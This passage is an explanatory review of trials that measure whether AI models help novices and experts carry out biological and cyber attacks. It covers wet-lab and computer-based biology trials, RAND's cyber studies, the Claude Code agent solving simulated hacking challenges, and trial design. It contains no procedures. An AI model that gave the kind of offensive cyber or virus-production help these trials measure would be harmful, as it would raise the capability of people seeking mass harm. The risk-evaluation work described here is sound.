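These weaknesses appear outside biology too. Meta also ran a cyberattack study with 62 of its employees, half of them security experts (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Each person spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then an hour on a different challenge with both the internet and Llama 3. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

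Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise caused by differences in skill. But because everyone worked without AI first, the effect of the model is mixed up with the effect of going second. Participants could apply what they had just learned, which would inflate the measured uplift. Some may also have rushed the second session because of scheduled meetings, which would reduce it. Wan and colleagues acknowledged both problems. Randomly choosing half the participants to start with AI would have been a simple fix.

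*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design. This RAND trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most results were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of the AI users had requests refused.

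RAND published these findings in May 2026, and its follow-up four weeks later made them look dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself. With newer Claude models and simple instructions that required no security knowledge, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

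The follow-up had no control group, so it was not an uplift study, but it shows how much a null result can depend on how people access the model. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI system alone alongside people with and without it. If the original trial had included the 2025 models working as agents, it could have shown whether they could already do more than participants achieved with them through a chat window. The follow-up may overstate the danger because nobody was defending the target systems. Sperisen and colleagues now want tests with active defenders, who may have AI tools of their own.

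### Two readings of the 2024 evidence

Walsh (2024) argued that the conclusions of both biology trials went further than their results. Walsh also objected that RAND's use of unnamed models made comparison with other studies difficult, and that numerical scores can hide why plans fail. Two bad plans with the same score may need very different improvements. A company that tests its own model also has a conflict of interest, while an independent group may not get access to unreleased models or versions without refusals.

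Researchers have since addressed some of these objections. Hong and colleagues tested hands-on laboratory work, and RAND named the models in its 2026 cyber trial, which a government body commissioned. But outside researchers still depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

Peppin and colleagues pointed out that a biological attack requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent, and they knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at these later steps. They also noted that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four early studies they reviewed, so the evidence was less independent than it appeared. They considered the claim that existing models posed a serious biological risk speculative, and thought policymakers should ask for better evidence before basing rules on that claim.

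That criticism was fair, but studies too immature to demonstrate a risk can't demonstrate safety either. Peppin and colleagues relied partly on these studies' null results when they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their summary of the field is also out of date, because none of the studies they reviewed that compared language models with the internet had found a clearly significant uplift, and *LLM Novice Uplift* has since found a large one on computer-based tasks. They are still right that studies should cover the whole chain, because even a laboratory trial leaves out obtaining the materials and avoiding detection.

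## What did the larger trials of 2025 and 2026 find, and which weaknesses remain?

Two trials published in February 2026 addressed some of the criticisms of the 2024 work. They tested largely the same models, but their results seem to contradict each other. In one, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and access to AI made no significant difference to how many of them completed the main tasks. In the other, novices worked at a computer, and access to AI more than tripled their accuracy.

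### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques tested, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. After safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received no protocols and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

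The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials to model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. To succeed on the primary outcome, a participant had to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus.

Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had AI. They relaxed one criterion late, cutting the required amount of virus to a fifth because the supplied materials were too scarce to reach the original amount. They made this change before learning which participants had AI, so it is unlikely to have been meant to favour one group. The ban on AI in the control group also seems to have held. Four control participants reported occasional use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

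Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). These tests were one-sided, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so the cell culture result is only suggestive.

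### Why 153 people were too few

Two of the three core tasks were far harder than expected from the pilot work. The table compares the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the sample size with the rates they observed.

| Task | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | With AI, assumed | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
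| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

With the assumed success rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. With the 6.6% rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. (An odds ratio compares the ratio of successes to failures in each group; here, 2 means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.) To have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, the trial would have needed about 315 people per group, four times as many as it had.

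The trial still ruled out a gain as large as the 22 percentage points that the researchers had planned for. The two completion rates imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 points, well short of 22. But that interval includes a rise from 7% to 13%, so AI may have nearly doubled the number of novices who could do the work.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and is consistent with the AI group's lead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing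 how few people had finished, and the interval is still compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

Only one other hands-on trial in this literature has a published control group of novices, a ten-person pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It cannot narrow the range, because its control group did well enough that even five successes out of five with AI would not have been a statistically significant improvement.

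### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

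After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters estimated again, in a second survey, the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, probably because novices did worse at the work than expected and AI helped them less than expected. A small reduction seems about right, since the trial's results contradicted a 15-point gain but none of its participants had laboratory training.

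The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk. Presumably they thought that laboratory skill was one obstacle among several.

### Why the computer-based trial found so much more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the computer-based trial, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

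The trial had 57 participants. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI from task to task. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task each. Ten people are a small sample of novices, no matter how many questions they answer. Some of the 57 also had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

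Even so, the gain is too large for these flaws to explain. Differences between the models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial either, because both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Someone answering a question at a computer can submit what the model wrote, and about four in five participants with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants also have to carry out the steps correctly by hand. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the work looks like.

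The scoring also differed. The computer-based trial gave credit for each question, while Active Site's main outcome required participants to complete a long chain of steps. If a model gives good advice nine times out of ten, its advice on a task with ten decisions will be good throughout only about a third of the time. This difference makes the trials' headline results less contradictory, since the AI group also led at nearly every individual step in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the two trials as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

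On a long virology task in the computer-based trial, participants with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (53% against 58%). The researchers suspected that giving everyone the key scientific paper had removed the search in which AI would have helped most. The result is only weak evidence that the trial's overall gain came from help with searching, because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and the models refused some requests.

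### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many readers took Active Site's result as proof that *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire only through practice, protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They focused on choosing the right DNA pieces and method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer.

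The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people's last attempts used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The original count therefore overstated how often people failed for lack of hands-on skill.

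This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, but 41% is probably too high. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, and some of the others might have failed at the bench even if they had chosen correctly. Fixing the advice also doesn't guarantee uplift, which depends on whether people with AI choose better than people without it. In the trial, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

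Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The models' improvement has limits, at least for complete plans. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can design whole cloning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6% overall. The failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. More often, the model handled the individual operations but did not combine them into a workable plan.

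Benchmarks like this one are closer to laboratory work than the multiple-choice tests on which models overtook experts in 2025. OpenAI has also built a set of 100 tasks on raw experimental data, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because tests that use the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. Harder benchmarks should predict laboratory performance better, but only trials with people can show whether they do.

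Users' skill with AI is the other uncertainty. In the computer-based trial, models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, for example 49% against 25% on one molecular biology test. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. More training in using AI might therefore raise the measured uplift, though in Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI were no more likely than lighter users to succeed at cell culture.

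### Trials with experts

Neither February trial tested whether AI helps people who already know biology, and there is a good argument that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices. A trained biologist needs help with fewer steps, can often recognise a wrong answer, and already has the lab skills that the novices lacked. If AI raises an expert's chance of success from 20% to 30%, it adds ten successes per hundred attempts. If it raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 1%, the relative gain is far larger, but it adds fewer than one success per hundred attempts. With these invented numbers, novice uplift would matter more only if novice attackers outnumbered expert ones by more than about 11 to 1. They might, because there are far more novices than experts, but nobody knows the true ratio.

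Most of the evidence on experts comes from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial, and that trial had groups of 8 to 10 people. (The tally left out the 2024 trials by OpenAI and Meta.)

Anthropic's later trials are not much bigger. In one, described in the system card (pre-release test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

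Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would consider a mean below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two failures, so none would have worked. In five runs without a human, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than when it assisted biologists.

Anthropic states that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, which makes this one of the few expert trials to find a significant effect. But the text gives no average for the control group and no confidence interval, so readers cannot judge the size of the gain. The trial had 12 people in one group and six in the other, so an effect had to be very large, around 1.5 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Significant results from trials this small tend to overstate the effect, because a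 modest measured gain would not have reached significance.

The comparison between models shows how noisy results from such small groups are. Ten people in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the ten who used its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been no worse, because the trials also differed in design. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and the earlier trial had its own control group of 11.

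In a second test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and outside graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. Anthropic also calls this test an uplift trial, although it describes no control group.

All of these experts worked on paper rather than in a lab, so it is still unknown whether AI makes experienced biologists more successful at lab work. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons, but the company was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of experts.

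### Trials that keep up with the models

Active Site's participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. They got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to affect the result much. By December 2026, Anthropic had released at least six successors to Opus 4 in the Opus line (4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). The last came out in July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI had moved from o3 through GPT-5 to GPT-6. The trial's main models were therefore one generation behind at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, by the companies' own numbering.

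Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a laboratory trial. In a February 2026 post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposed keeping benchmarks for each release and adding a large trial of several models about twice a year. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Forecasters would register predictions before each trial, as they did for Active Site, to show how surprising the results were.

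Large trials are affordable. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so one four times the size should cost well under four times as much. Righetti thinks people who can run such a study are scarcer than money. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and the organization intends to repeat it.

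Two trials a year would still leave gaps, because a company releasing models at the pace of the Opus line since May 2025 would release two or three between trials. Publication adds further delay. Active Site's paper came out six months after the last session. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear, could help when regulators need constant evidence.

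Righetti also admits that the schedule suits only releases that a company can reverse. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release. The same applies to any model if a few months of elevated risk would be intolerable.

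Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of whole teams of experts now, including teams working on new designs rather than published methods. These studies will be harder to run than novice trials because experts are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

Righetti's last proposal is that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Anthropic (2026) already does some of this. It released its June model in two forms, and the one for general use, Claude Fable 5, blocks high-risk biology tasks. If the danger turns out to be small, early filters will have turned away scientists with legitimate questions for little benefit. Righetti expects early use to reduce this problem, because developers can correct the filters' mistakes before the safeguards become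 urgent.
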